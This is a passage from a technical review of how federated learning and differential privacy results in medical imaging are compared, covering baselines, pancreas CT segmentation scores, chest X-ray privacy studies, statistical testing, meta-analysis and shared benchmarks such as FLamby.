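### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | Question it answers |
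|---|---|
| A model trained on all the hospitals' pooled records | How much accuracy do the hospitals lose by keeping their records apart? |
| A model trained at one hospital | Would that hospital gain by joining? |
| The same model from the same starting point, trained without noise | How much accuracy does differential privacy cost? |
| Standard federated averaging | Does a new federated algorithm improve on the usual one? |

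An algorithm that beats federated averaging may still be worse than a model a hospital could train alone, so a paper that compares against one baseline can leave the other comparisons open. In the tables of the heart disease review by Li and colleagues, eight of the 22 studies compare a federated model with a pooled one, and nine compare federated models only with each other, although one of those nine, by Linardos and colleagues, also trained pooled models.

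Even a "one hospital alone" baseline can mean several things. *Auto-FedAvg* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) trained models to outline the pancreas on CT scans from three simulated clients, each a public collection: the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (281 scans), Pancreas-CT (82) and BTCV (30). *Auto-FedRL* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used the same division of the scans and added a model trained on pooled data. The table gives Dice scores in percent on each collection's test scans.

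| Model | Decathlon | Pancreas-CT | BTCV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Decathlon only | 69.4 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| Trained on Pancreas-CT only | 49.7 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 59.4 |
| Trained on BTCV only | 42.4 | 61.2 | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Federated averaging | 71.9 | 78.4 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| Guo's best federated method | 73.2 | 81.2 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Pooled data | 74.5 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 76.3 |

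Federated averaging beats the average of the three single-collection models by more than 13 points. If each client uses its own model on its own scans, the average is 65.3 and the gain is 7.8 points. Against the best single model, which was trained on Decathlon, the gain is 4.9 points. A paper could report any of these as the benefit of federated learning.

The benefit also varies by client. BTCV's score rises by 18 points, from 51.1 to 69.1, when it joins the federation. But using the Decathlon model would give BTCV 63.8, so the federation adds only about five points beyond that. Decathlon, the largest client, gains only 2.4 points.

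Guo's best method beats the pooled model, which researchers often treat as an upper limit, by 0.3 points. This lead comes entirely from BTCV, which has ten test scans but counts for a third of the average. The pooled model is better on the other two collections, and it leads by 1.0 point (76.0 to 75.0) if all 130 test scans count equally. Guo's team also adjusted the federated model's learning rates and other settings throughout training, but does not describe similar tuning for the pooled model. A federated model that beats its pooled baseline is often a sign that the pooled model could have been trained better.

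Federated averaging also has more than one version. Xia's team ran a second experiment on COVID-19 lesions in CT scans from China, Japan and Italy. One version of their new method scored 61.9, higher than federated averaging weighted by number of scans (61.4) but lower than federated averaging with equal weights (62.0). The new method would have looked like an improvement if the table had included only the scan-weighted baseline.

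### Three baselines for the pancreas

Shi and colleagues describe three federated studies that used these pancreas collections, all with federated averaging as the baseline. The baseline scored 73.11% in Xia's study, 56.9% in a study by Shen's team and 74.5% in a study by Deng and colleagues, who proposed FedRNN. Federated averaging itself explains little of the 16-point gap between the first two scores.

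Shen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained models to outline pancreatic tumours as well as the pancreas in *Multi-task Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Pancreas Segmentation*. Only the Decathlon scans have tumour labels. The overall score of 56.9 is the average of three client scores, and the Decathlon score is the average of 75.1 for the pancreas and 20.2 for tumours. Leaving out the tumour score allows a comparison on the pancreas alone.

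| Federated averaging, Dice (%) | Xia | Shen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decathlon, pancreas | 71.9 | 75.1 | +3.2 |
| Pancreas-CT | 78.4 | 80.6 | +2.2 |
| BTCV | 69.1 | 42.6 | −26.5 |
| Average for the pancreas | 73.1 | 66.1 | −7.0 |
| Decathlon, tumours | not tested | 20.2 | |
| Reported average | 73.1 | 56.9 | −16.2 |

The tumour labels account for about nine of the 16 points. The other seven come from BTCV alone, because Shen's baseline is better than Xia's on the two larger collections.

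The two teams' methods differed in many ways that could have affected their BTCV results. Shen's team trained on 60% of each collection and tested on 20%, which leaves about six BTCV test scans, while Xia's team used about a third for training and a third for testing. The teams also used different network designs. To protect privacy, Shen's clients sent only the largest 25% of their parameter changes in each round, so their baseline was not quite standard federated averaging.

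Shen's model trained only on Decathlon scored 4.4 on BTCV, while Xia's scored 63.8. For the models trained only on Pancreas-CT, the scores were 5.0 and 53.0. These models were trained without federation, so neither the averaging nor the 25% rule can explain Shen's low scores. BTCV also made up about 8% of the training scans in both studies. The cause is likely something in how Shen's team prepared the scans or labels, such as a mismatch in orientation, but the team did not investigate this.

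Deng's 74.5 is only 1.4 points above Xia's baseline. Shi and colleagues name the three collections but don't report how the scans were divided or how large the test sets were, so the cause of this gap can't be determined. A different random choice of ten BTCV test scans could produce a gap this large. If one of those scans falls from a Dice score of 80 to 20, the BTCV client's score drops by six points and the overall average by two.

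A reader who can't match the test sets can at least compare each method with its own baseline.

| Method | Federated averaging in the same paper | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-FedAvg (Xia) | 73.1 | 74.2 | 1.1 |
| Auto-FedRL (Guo) | 73.1 | 76.6 | 3.5 |
| DWA (Shen) | 56.9 | 61.4 | 4.5 |
| DWA (Deng) | 74.5 | 77.7 | 3.2 |
| FedRNN (Deng) | 74.5 | 78.7 | 4.2 |

Dynamic weight averaging (DWA) gives more weight to clients whose errors are falling slowly. Its two scores differ by 16 points, but its two gains differ by only 1.3. Gains are a better guide than scores here, though a poor baseline leaves more room for improvement. Only the first two rows can be ranked directly, because they share the same test scans and baseline.

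The gain in Shen's average also masks a loss on tumours, where DWA lowered the score from 20.2 to 13.9 while raising the BTCV score from 42.6 to 59.6. The model trained on Decathlon alone scored 31.1 on tumours, better than every federated model in the paper, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find tumours would have done better training by itself.

### Starting weights

Researchers usually start training medical image models from *pretrained* weights, the parameters of a model that has already learned from other images, rather than from random values. This choice has a modest effect on ordinary training but a large effect on private training.

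*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compares three starting points for training the same network to recognise five labels on chest X-rays, including "no finding". The initial weights came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs; DINOv3, a general image model trained without labels; or 213,921 MIMIC-CXR X-rays with the same five labels. The study aimed to protect the patients in PadChest, which has 110,525 frontal X-rays from 67,205 people. The team split PadChest by patient and tested every model on the same 22,045 held-out images. The privacy guarantee covers single images, with a delta of 0.000006.

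| Starting weights | AUC without noise | Epsilon | AUC with noise | Probe AUC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 8.6 | 76.6% | 82.7% |
| DINOv3 | 89.5% | 7.7 | 77.4% | 82.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 90.0% | 8.2 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 1.0 | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 90.0% | 0.7 | 83.9% | 87.2% |

Without noise, models trained from the three sets of starting weights score within 1.2 points of each other. Near an epsilon of 8, the model pretrained on X-rays scores 9.2 points higher than the one pretrained on photographs. It still scores 7.3 points higher when its epsilon is 0.7 and the other model's is 8.6. A reader who compared two papers only by epsilon and AUC might credit the training method with an advantage that came from the starting weights.

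The baseline without noise has to start from the same weights as the private model. The loss from privacy is 12.2 points with ImageNet weights and 4.2 with MIMIC-CXR weights. The apparent loss would fall to 3.0 points if the private MIMIC-CXR model were compared with the non-private ImageNet model, and rise to 13.4 if the private ImageNet model were compared with the non-private MIMIC-CXR model.

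The MIMIC-CXR result would be easier to interpret with one more baseline, the pretrained model tested on PadChest without further training. That model had already learned the same five labels, so it might do well without putting any PadChest patient's privacy at risk. The study's results table doesn't include this baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 85.8% came from private training on PadChest.

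The last two columns of the table give scores for different models. The AUC with noise is an *end-to-end* score for the complete privately trained model. For the *probe* score, the team froze everything except the last layer, which turns the image features into diagnoses, and trained a new last layer on the frozen features. With ImageNet weights and an epsilon of 8.6, this raised the AUC from 76.6% to 82.7%. Without noise, the two scores differ by at most 0.2 points. The noise therefore left much of the useful information in the features, but the privately trained last layer made poor predictions from it.

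A probe score helps diagnose what went wrong, but the stated epsilon doesn't cover it. Training another layer on patients' data adds privacy loss, which the team leaves to future work to measure. Comparing one study's probe score with another's end-to-end score could show a difference of about six points where none exists.

### Chance, repeated runs and tuning

A score can change for two reasons unrelated to the method. The first is that training involves random choices, such as the order of the images. The usual check is to repeat the training with different random *seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random choices. The second is that the test patients are only a sample of those the model might be used on. The usual check is a confidence interval, often from a *bootstrap*, in which a program redraws the test cases many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each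 time.

Bootstrapping the test set and repeating the training measure different sources of uncertainty. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points from 1,000 bootstrap samples, which reflect the choice of test images but do not include variation between training runs. Repeated runs matter more than usual in private training because the added noise also varies from run to run. The nine-point gap between starting weights is far too large to be due to chance, but the 0.4-point gap between the ImageNet models at epsilons of 3.5 and 1.0 could easily be due to chance.

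Xia and colleagues repeated each federated run three times on the same test scans. Their method scored 74.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, against 73.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 for federated averaging, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gain. They also tested each client separately and found significant gains on the two smaller clients. On Decathlon, their method scored 0.6 points lower, but the difference was not significant.

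*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the others, but only 13% of the papers on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining structures) tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The typical lead was 0.01 in accuracy or Dice score, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

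The team then estimated, for each paper, the probability that the winner was not really better than the runner-up. This probability depends on the size of the lead, the number of test images and how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose model A classifies 425 of 500 images correctly and model B 420. If A alone is right on 25 images and B alone on 20, their 45 disagreements split almost evenly, and the chance that B is at least as good is about 23%. If the models disagree on only five images and A is right on all of them, that chance is under 2%. With 4,000 images and the same proportions as in the first case, it also falls to about 2%.

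| Probability that the claim is false | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The team calculates that a classification study needs a test set at least eight times the median size (about 4,000 images) to support a lead of 0.01, and a segmentation study needs one about ten times the median (620). Papers seldom report how often two models agree, so the team estimated this from other datasets. The broad result held when they tried higher and lower values.

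Privacy researchers often want to show that their model is no worse than one trained on pooled data. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the test set may have too few patients to detect one. A sounder method is to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, say 0.02 in AUC, and then calculate the confidence interval for the difference. If the interval runs from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.02, the study has not shown that the model is no worse, because the loss could exceed 0.02.

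Tuning can affect results more than either kind of chance. Guo and colleagues gained 3.5 points over federated averaging on the pancreas scans by adjusting training settings during the run. Xia's team reports that the baseline used the settings that worked best for training at each client alone. Shen and colleagues ran DWA five times with different settings, scoring between 47.3 and 61.4, and ran federated averaging once, scoring 56.9. Their headline result is a comparison of DWA's best run with that single baseline run. DWA's average over the five runs is 54.8, which is lower than the baseline's score.

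In a fair comparison, researchers try the same number of settings for the new method and each baseline, and choose the settings using validation data before anyone looks at the test scores. Papers should state how many settings the researchers tried for each method.

### Running time, data sent and security

Two methods with equal accuracy and equal privacy protection may still differ greatly in how much computing and communication they need. Li and colleagues found that only three of the 22 heart studies clearly reported system or communication overhead, and nine more did so in part. Budrionis and colleagues found that a federated model predicted deaths in intensive care about as well as one trained on pooled data, but training took about nine times as long and prediction about 40 times as long. The slower prediction may not matter to a doctor who checks one patient at a time.

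The amount of data sent is easy to estimate. The network that Tayebi Arasteh's team used for X-rays has 49 million parameters, which take up about 196 megabytes at four bytes each. In 100 rounds of federated averaging, each hospital would receive and send all the parameters once per round, or about 39 gigabytes in total. If encryption made each number ten times as long, the total would be about 390 gigabytes.

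Percentages and speedups can mislead when readers don't know what was measured. Yaqoob and colleagues, one of the teams in the heart review, cut the number of training rounds by about 38%. If a method like this sent twice as much data in each round, it would send 24% more data overall. Guo's team describes one way of searching for settings as 690 times faster than another (0.012 seconds against 8.2), but these times cover only the search step, not the whole training run.

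Communication traffic also depends on the number of participating hospitals, or clients. Xia's method regularly relearns each client's weight, which requires the server to send every client the models of all the others. The extra traffic, as a fraction of ordinary federated averaging, is (K − 1)/(2t), where K is the number of clients and t is the number of rounds between updates. With three clients and an update every five rounds, it is 20%. With 16 clients and the same interval, it would be 150%. Traffic figures also don't measure the loss of privacy when each client sees the others' individual models, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

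Secure aggregation and encryption add their own delays. Späth and colleagues' federated survival model, which used secure aggregation, ranked patients as well as a pooled model did (0.76 for both on a measure similar to the AUC). Its running time rose with the number of clients, so a time measured with three clients is a poor guide to the time with 30.

Comparing the cost of two encrypted methods takes four kinds of information:

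| Cost | What to report |
|---|---|
| Time | Total time for training and for one prediction, including the preparation of keys and waiting for other hospitals |
| Data sent | Bytes sent and received by each hospital over the whole run |
| Hardware | Processors and memory at each hospital, and the speed of the network between them |
| Security | The security level in bits, how many participants may collude, and whether the method still works if they break the rules |

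A security level of 128 bits means that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Weaker settings usually run faster, so running times can't be compared without their security levels. Assumptions about participants matter as much, because protecting a hospital even if all the others collude usually requires more work than protecting it when a majority are assumed to be honest.

In Shen's simulation, the server and clients ran on one machine, so their messages never crossed a hospital network. For such a study, the number of bytes exchanged is more useful to others than the running time in hours.

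### Combining results from several studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* (2025) is a meta-analysis of nine studies with 1.4 million patients. It found an average AUC of 0.81 for federated models (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85) and 0.82 for models trained on pooled data (0.77 to 0.86).

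The two averages are close, but the studies behind them vary a lot. The reviewers measured this with I², the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance. It was 78% for the federated models and 72% for the pooled ones, and 50% already counts as high. Some studies predicted death within 24 hours and others within 30 days, in intensive care, emergency departments or patients with one disease, so an average AUC across them doesn't describe any hospital's patients.

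The wide intervals mostly reflect those differences between tasks, so they reveal little about federated learning. Each of the nine studies trained both kinds of model for the same task, so it would be better to calculate the difference within each study and average those differences. Suppose the federated model's AUC is 0.90 against the other model's 0.91 in one study, and 0.70 against 0.71 in another. Averaging each model's AUCs separately gives 0.80 and 0.81 with wide intervals, and loses the information that the federated model is 0.01 behind in both studies.

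The federated model did better in four of the nine studies, slightly worse in three, and about the same in two. This rough count fits a small average difference, but the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because two used the same public intensive-care dataset and one supplied 87% of all the patients. The reviewers judged four of the nine to be at high risk of bias, and none of the nine reported calibration. The reviewers pooled only AUCs, so the pooled results provide no evidence about privacy.

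Li and colleagues reviewed 22 heart studies and decided against a meta-analysis because the tasks, types of data, federated methods, tests and accuracy measures differed too much. Their choice was sound, also because the review's tables give no pooled baseline for more than half of the studies, so those studies could not be included in an average of the accuracy lost through federated training.

Pooling results makes sense when the studies predict the same outcome over a similar period, use the same accuracy measure and baseline, and test on different patients. Each study also has to report the difference between its privacy-preserving model and the baseline with a confidence interval, which requires no extra training once the team has trained both. If only a few studies meet these conditions, reviewers can average those and list the others in a table with their test sets and baselines.

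## A worked comparison of chest X-ray classifiers trained with differential privacy

Several teams have trained chest X-ray classifiers with differential privacy and reported an epsilon, but their models had different tasks. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Private, fair and accurate*, trained a model to recognise eight labels, such as fluid around the right lung. Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021), in *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, looked for pneumonia in children. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning for COVID-19 Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for COVID-19. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues lists all three, along with 2024 studies by Yan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the review's figures, and the last column shows the difference between them.

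| Study | Measure | Without noise | With noise | Epsilon | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | AUC | 99% | 96.5% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Nguyen | Accuracy | 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 9 |
| Zhang | Accuracy | 92.9% | 84.7% | 1 | 8.2 |
| Tayebi Arasteh | AUC | 89.7% | 84.0% | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Ziller | AUC | 96% | 84% | 0.5 | 12 |

The original papers don't support most of the apparent ranking of these models. In that ranking, Yan's model comes first by both score and points lost, Nguyen's also does well, with 90% accuracy at the strictest epsilon, and Ziller's is last or tied for last.

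### Checking the figures

Yan's lead depends partly on the choice of dataset. At an epsilon of 2, the team's method had an AUC of 0.942 on one X-ray collection, 0.966 on another and 0.989 on a third, and the review includes only the middle result. The 4.7-point spread between collections is nearly twice the 2.5 points the model lost when trained with differential privacy.

Ziller and colleagues report an AUC of 0.848 at an epsilon of 0.52, which the review truncates to 84%, so the loss is 11.2 points, not 12. The review omits a second model they trained with less noise, which had an AUC of 0.882 at an epsilon of 2.69. The review's liver CT row comes from the same paper but switches from AUC to Dice score. The paper reports Dice scores of 0.950 without noise and 0.943 with it, at an epsilon of 0.12, not 0.5. The row's AUC of 96% was probably copied by mistake from the X-ray model.

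For the largest study, the review quotes 84.0% at an epsilon of 0.5, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues highlight 83.1% at 0.29 and 87.4% at 7.89.

In *Privacy in Practice*, Lange, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise COVID-19. The study includes attack tests, so the table compares it with the three studies above.

| | Tayebi Arasteh | Ziller | Nguyen | Lange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
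| Labels | Eight, each present or absent | Pneumonia or healthy | COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal | COVID-19 or normal |
| Images | 193,311 | 5,787 | 620 and 950 (two datasets) | 9,040 |
| Patients | 45,016 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Test images | 39,809, split by patient | 624, fixed by the dataset | 20%, or 124 and 190 | 15%, or about 1,356 |
| External test | None | None | None | None |
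| Measure | AUC, averaged over labels | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy and F1 |
| Starting weights of private model | MIMIC-CXR X-rays | Not reported | Not reported | Pneumonia X-rays |
| Score without noise | 89.7% | 96.0% | 99.2% or 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Score with noise | 87.4%; 83.1% | 88.2%; 84.8% | Shown only in a graph | 75.2% |
| Epsilon | 7.89; 0.29 | 2.69; 0.52 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Delta | 0.000006 | 0.00001 | Not reported | 0.0001 |
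| Privacy unit | Image | Unclear for X-rays | Not reported | Image |
| Accountant | Rényi, according to the review | Gaussian differential privacy | Not reported | Not named |
| Attack test | None | None | None | Membership inference |

None of the four teams tested its model on another hospital's patients. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a separate multi-hospital study by Tayebi Arasteh's group in which external results hardly changed at epsilons from about 1 to 10, so the performance loss measured on internal patients may overstate the loss elsewhere.

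### Results without a usable epsilon

Nguyen's result can't be compared with any of the others because its epsilon does not cover the classifier. The team simulated five hospitals that jointly trained a generator of artificial X-rays, and added noise during that training. The classifier then learned from both artificial and real images, with no noise protecting the real ones.

The generator's epsilon has its own problems. The team used a definition of differential privacy without a delta, which Gaussian noise cannot satisfy. If one patient's record slightly shifts the bell curve of possible results, the ratio between the old and new curves grows without limit in the tails, so no finite epsilon covers every result. The team's formula for the noisy update also omits the clipping step, which the guarantee depends on.

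Even the loss in accuracy is uncertain. The review's 99% matches an accuracy of 0.992 that the paper reports on the smaller dataset, but another of its comparisons, on the same dataset after the same 200 epochs, gives 0.963. If the accuracy with noise is 90%, the loss is either nine points or six. The paper's other scores also need care. For COVID-19 cases in the larger dataset, a model trained at one hospital has a precision of 0.871, a sensitivity of 0.848 and an F1 of 0.907, but an F1 can never be higher than the average of precision and sensitivity, which is 0.860 here.

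*FedDPGAN* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) also combined federated learning with a noisy image generator. It comes from a different team than the Zhang study in the review's table, although both report an accuracy of 92.9% without noise. The 2021 model scored 94.5% with noise, but the paper states no epsilon. Lange's team calculated one from the published settings, assuming the 500 rounds shown in the paper's graphs, and got more than 5 × 10¹³ for one client. The strictest setting gave an epsilon of 19.6. With an epsilon in the trillions, the 1.6-point gain doesn't show how privacy protection affects accuracy.

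Both generator studies could become comparable without a new method. Anything calculated only from differentially private output keeps the same guarantee, so a classifier trained only on artificial images would have the same epsilon as the generator. The teams would need to clip the gradients, state delta and the noise multiplier, and report the classifier's accuracy on real test images.

### Comparing losses from two baselines

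The studies by Tayebi Arasteh and Ziller are a better match. Both used DP-SGD, measured AUC and trained a model without noise for comparison. The review's table lists both at 84%. In the original papers, Tayebi Arasteh's model lost 6.6 points at an epsilon of 0.29 and Ziller's lost 11.2 at 0.52, so Tayebi Arasteh's seems to have lost less accuracy under a stricter guarantee.

But Tayebi Arasteh's team had two large advantages. It trained on 153,502 images, 35 times as many as Ziller's 4,389. With more images, each one has less influence on the model, so the same epsilon requires less noise relative to the useful signal. The team also started with a network pretrained on 210,652 MIMIC-CXR X-rays. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the network learned no useful features under differential privacy when trained from scratch. In the PadChest experiment described earlier, differences in starting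 weights alone changed the results by about nine points, about twice the 4.6-point gap between these two losses.

The loss also depends on the label. At an epsilon of 7.89, Tayebi Arasteh's model lost 1.6 points on fluid around the right lung and 3.8 on congestion. Labels that were already hard to recognise without noise tended to lose the most. A study that tested only the easy labels would have reported a smaller loss with the same method. Chance also affects the results, since the AUCs from Ziller's ten private runs ranged from 0.814 to 0.881.

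The teams used different privacy accountants. Under the older Rényi accounting, Ziller's epsilon of 0.52 rises to 0.62 according to the paper's text, or 0.64 according to its table, which would make Tayebi Arasteh's guarantee look even stricter. Counting by patient makes that guarantee look weaker. UKA-CXR, the dataset Tayebi Arasteh's team used, has 4.3 images per patient on average, and the group rule turns an epsilon of 0.29 per image into 1.16 for a patient with four images. A child with one X-ray in Ziller's study has an epsilon of 0.52. Ziller's team doesn't report the number of children, so a reader can't tell how many had more than one X-ray.

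The privacy guarantee at an epsilon of 7.89 is also weaker at the patient level. For a patient with two images, the rule gives an epsilon of 15.8 and a delta of 0.03. For a patient with three, delta is above 1, so the guarantee is meaningless. The loss of 2.3 points is small, but many of the patients have no proven protection.

To rank the two methods, a team would need to rerun them on the same X-rays. The children's dataset is public, so both networks could be trained on it and tested on the same 624 images, with the noise set by the same privacy accountant. Running Tayebi Arasteh's network with and without the MIMIC-CXR weights would show how much the weights contribute. Another run on 4,389 images from UKA-CXR would show the effect of dataset size.

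### One model, two losses

Lange's results seem the worst, with accuracy 21.6 points lower at an epsilon of 1 than without noise, but the two figures come from different models. The best model without noise, which reached 96.8%, was pretrained on ImageNet and used ReLU, the usual *activation function* (the simple calculation a network applies to each layer's output). The best private model reached 75.2% after pretraining on pneumonia X-rays, and used tanh, which tends to keep gradients small so that clipping removes less.

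| Lange's ResNet18 models | No noise | Epsilon 10 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, ReLU | 96.8% | 85.5% | Did not learn |
| Pneumonia weights, tanh | 79.9% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

Lange's private model lost 21.6 points compared with the best ordinary model, but only 4.7 compared with the same model trained without noise. A hospital that could otherwise use the best ordinary model would therefore lose 21.6 points, 4.7 directly from the noise and the rest from switching to a noise-tolerant model. The private model in the 2024 study by Zhang's team lost 8.2 points at the same epsilon, which looks much better than Lange's 21.6-point loss but somewhat worse than the 4.7-point loss.

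Lange's own models can be ranked against each other because they share test images and privacy settings, but the ranking depends on the metric. At an epsilon of 1, the best ResNet18 has higher accuracy than the best ResNet50 (75.2% vs. 72.0%) but a lower F1 score (70.5% vs. 72.5%). The team fixed the random seed, so it would need to repeat the runs with different seeds to show whether either gap is more than chance.

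Lange's team trained its starting weights on X-rays from the children's pneumonia dataset, using as public data the same dataset that Ziller's team treated as private. Lange's team also found that 1,341 of these images, all normal, were in the COVID-19 collection, and removed the duplicates. Otherwise, the model would have seen some of its "private" patients before private training began. The children's dataset seems to exist in more than one version, since Lange counts 5,856 images and Ziller counts 5,787.

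### Same database, different task

Lange's team tabulated earlier COVID-19 studies and concluded that differences in data, tasks and epsilon prevent a fair comparison. Two of those studies, by Müftüoğlu and colleagues (2020) and Ho and colleagues (2022), show why. The third column of the table below is the accuracy of a model that labels every X-ray normal, calculated from the number of images in each class.

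| Study | Classes | Always "normal" | Without noise | With noise | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müftüoğlu | 2 | 62.7% | 94.7% | 71.0% | 5.98 |
| Ho | 3 | 67.3% | 95.3% | 68.7% | 39.4 |
| Lange | 2 | 60.0% | 96.8% | 75.2% | 1 |

The three losses are similar, at 23.7, 26.6 and 21.6 points. But if the test images have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, Ho's private model is only 1.4 points better than always answering "normal", while Lange's is 15.2 points better, so Ho's model lost nearly everything it had learned.

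Ho and Lange used the same public database, so their methods can be ranked without data from new patients. Lange's team left out the pneumonia class and almost half of the normal images, so both methods would have to be run on the same images and classes. They would also need to use the same epsilon and add noise in the same way, because the hospitals in Ho's federated project added the noise themselves.

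### Attacks and subgroups

Lange's team ran 100 membership attacks on each model, choosing the strongest of four types, and measured the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This difference was 0.21 to 0.27 without noise and 0.19 to 0.23 at an epsilon of 0.1. They concluded that differential privacy did little to stop these attacks and that an epsilon of 10 was a reasonable choice.

That conclusion is doubtful because the result at an epsilon of 0.1 exceeds a proven limit. The cap on true positive rates given earlier implies that the true and false positive rates can't differ by more than e^ε − 1 + δ. At this epsilon, that is 0.105, about half the measured difference. Lange and colleagues suggest that the limit fails because training errors don't follow a bell curve, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the errors. Either the privacy accounting or the attack measurement is probably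 wrong. The measurement seems more likely, because the score is nearly constant even for models that hardly work. Repeating the attack with randomly assigned membership would show how much of the 0.2 appears when nothing can leak.

Other chest X-ray studies tested reconstruction attacks instead of membership inference. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) compares attempts to reconstruct X-rays from models trained with and without differential privacy. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2022) studies reconstruction in a federated setting. If one model was tested against reconstruction and another against membership inference, readers can't rank their defences unless someone runs both attacks on both models.

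Results for patient groups are also hard to compare. Tayebi Arasteh's team reports a "statistical parity difference", but its formula compares how often predictions are *correct* in two groups, while the usual one compares how often they are *positive*. By this measure, older patients did slightly worse at every privacy level, and the advantage for patients under 30 grew as privacy became stricter. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness* instead compares each group's AUC with the AUC for all patients, and finds gaps similar to those of models trained without differential privacy.

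### Which pairs can be ranked

The five studies in the review's table form ten pairs, and none of them can be ranked directly. The three pairs among Yan, Tayebi Arasteh and Ziller can be compared on AUC loss, though each loss comes at a different epsilon. The other seven can't be compared at all as published. Four of them include Nguyen, which lacks a valid epsilon for its classifier, and the other three would compare Zhang's loss in accuracy with a loss in AUC. The next table adds the other studies.

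| Results | Judgement | What would allow a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ziller at epsilons of 0.52 and 2.69 | Can be ranked | Nothing more |
| Lange's models at one epsilon | Can be ranked on a stated measure | Repeated runs, to rule out chance |
| Tayebi Arasteh and Ziller | Loss only | Both methods on the children's X-rays, with the same starting weights and accountant |
| Yan and either of those two | Loss only | A shared dataset and split, and the same epsilon, delta and privacy unit |
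| Lange and Ho | Loss only, beside the score for always answering "normal" | One list of images and classes, and the same epsilon |
| Lange and Zhang (2024) | Loss only, from a baseline of the same kind | A shared dataset and split, and the same delta and privacy unit |
| Lange and Ziller | Not at all | AUCs from Lange's saved predictions for a comparison of losses, then a shared dataset |
| Nguyen or *FedDPGAN* and any other | Not at all | A classifier trained only on artificial images, with a full privacy statement |

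### What newer studies report

Some recent work avoids these problems by comparing models within one study. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, uses the same five labels on every chest X-ray dataset. It compares each set of starting weights without differential privacy and at four privacy levels (epsilon at most 1, 3, 6 and 9), and tests the differences statistically. Readers can therefore rank the starting weights directly, which they cannot do by comparing any two of the older papers.

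The statistical tests aren't corrected for multiple comparisons, so about one in 20 comparisons between equally good starting weights would look significant by chance. Each epsilon covers training only up to the epoch with the best validation score. If training continued past that epoch, the later epochs helped to identify it as the best but don't count towards epsilon.

The privacy values in newer papers can also be misleading, even when both epsilon and delta are stated. *Impact of differential privacy on breast ultrasound image classification performance*, accepted for publication in September 2025, recommends an epsilon of at least 1 with a delta of 0.1. At an epsilon of 1, its model had an AUC of 94.1%, against 96.1% at an epsilon of 10 with a delta of 0.00001. The first guarantee looks ten times as strict, but much of that gap comes from its larger delta. For a single release with Gaussian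 noise, an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 0.1 is equivalent to an epsilon of about 4 at a delta of 0.00001.

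## Building and using shared benchmarks

The chest X-ray studies were hard to rank because each team had chosen its own data, measure, privacy settings and baseline. With a shared *benchmark*, organisers make these choices before anyone trains a model. They publish the data, tests and rules, so that results differ only because of the method.

### What the organisers have to fix

| Choice | What the organisers publish |
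|---|---|
| Data | A list of files with a version number |
| Division | Which file belongs to which hospital |
| Test patients | A split by patient, with the test labels kept secret |
| Accuracy measure | The scoring program, including how it averages over hospitals |
| Baselines | Code and scores for pooled, single-hospital and standard federated models |
| Tuning budget | How many settings a team may try, and on which patients |
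| Privacy unit | Image, patient or hospital |
| Epsilon grid | A few fixed values, such as 1, 3 and 8, with one delta and one accountant |
| Attacker | What the attacker sees and already knows, and which attack every model faces |
| Audit | The planted records and the number of comparison models |

The first six rows are enough for a benchmark of accuracy, and a team can take part by sending in its predictions. The last four need much more, because a strong membership attack requires dozens of comparison models. The organisers therefore need the team's training program and the computing time to run it repeatedly. With 20 methods, 22 datasets and 64 comparison models, they would have to train 28,160 models for a single privacy setting. The computing required probably explains much of why benchmark builders leave privacy out.

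The epsilon grid is easy by comparison, and it would have prevented the X-ray results from being reported at different epsilons, 0.29 and 0.52. If the organisers calculate epsilon themselves from each team's noise, sampling and number of steps, differences between privacy accountants also stop affecting the comparison.

### FLamby

*FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known benchmark for federated learning between hospitals. It uses seven public medical datasets, including breast tissue slides from two Dutch hospitals, skin photographs from six imaging systems, kidney CT scans and a table of 740 heart patients. Each dataset is divided among two to six clients and has a fixed training and test split, one accuracy measure and a baseline model.

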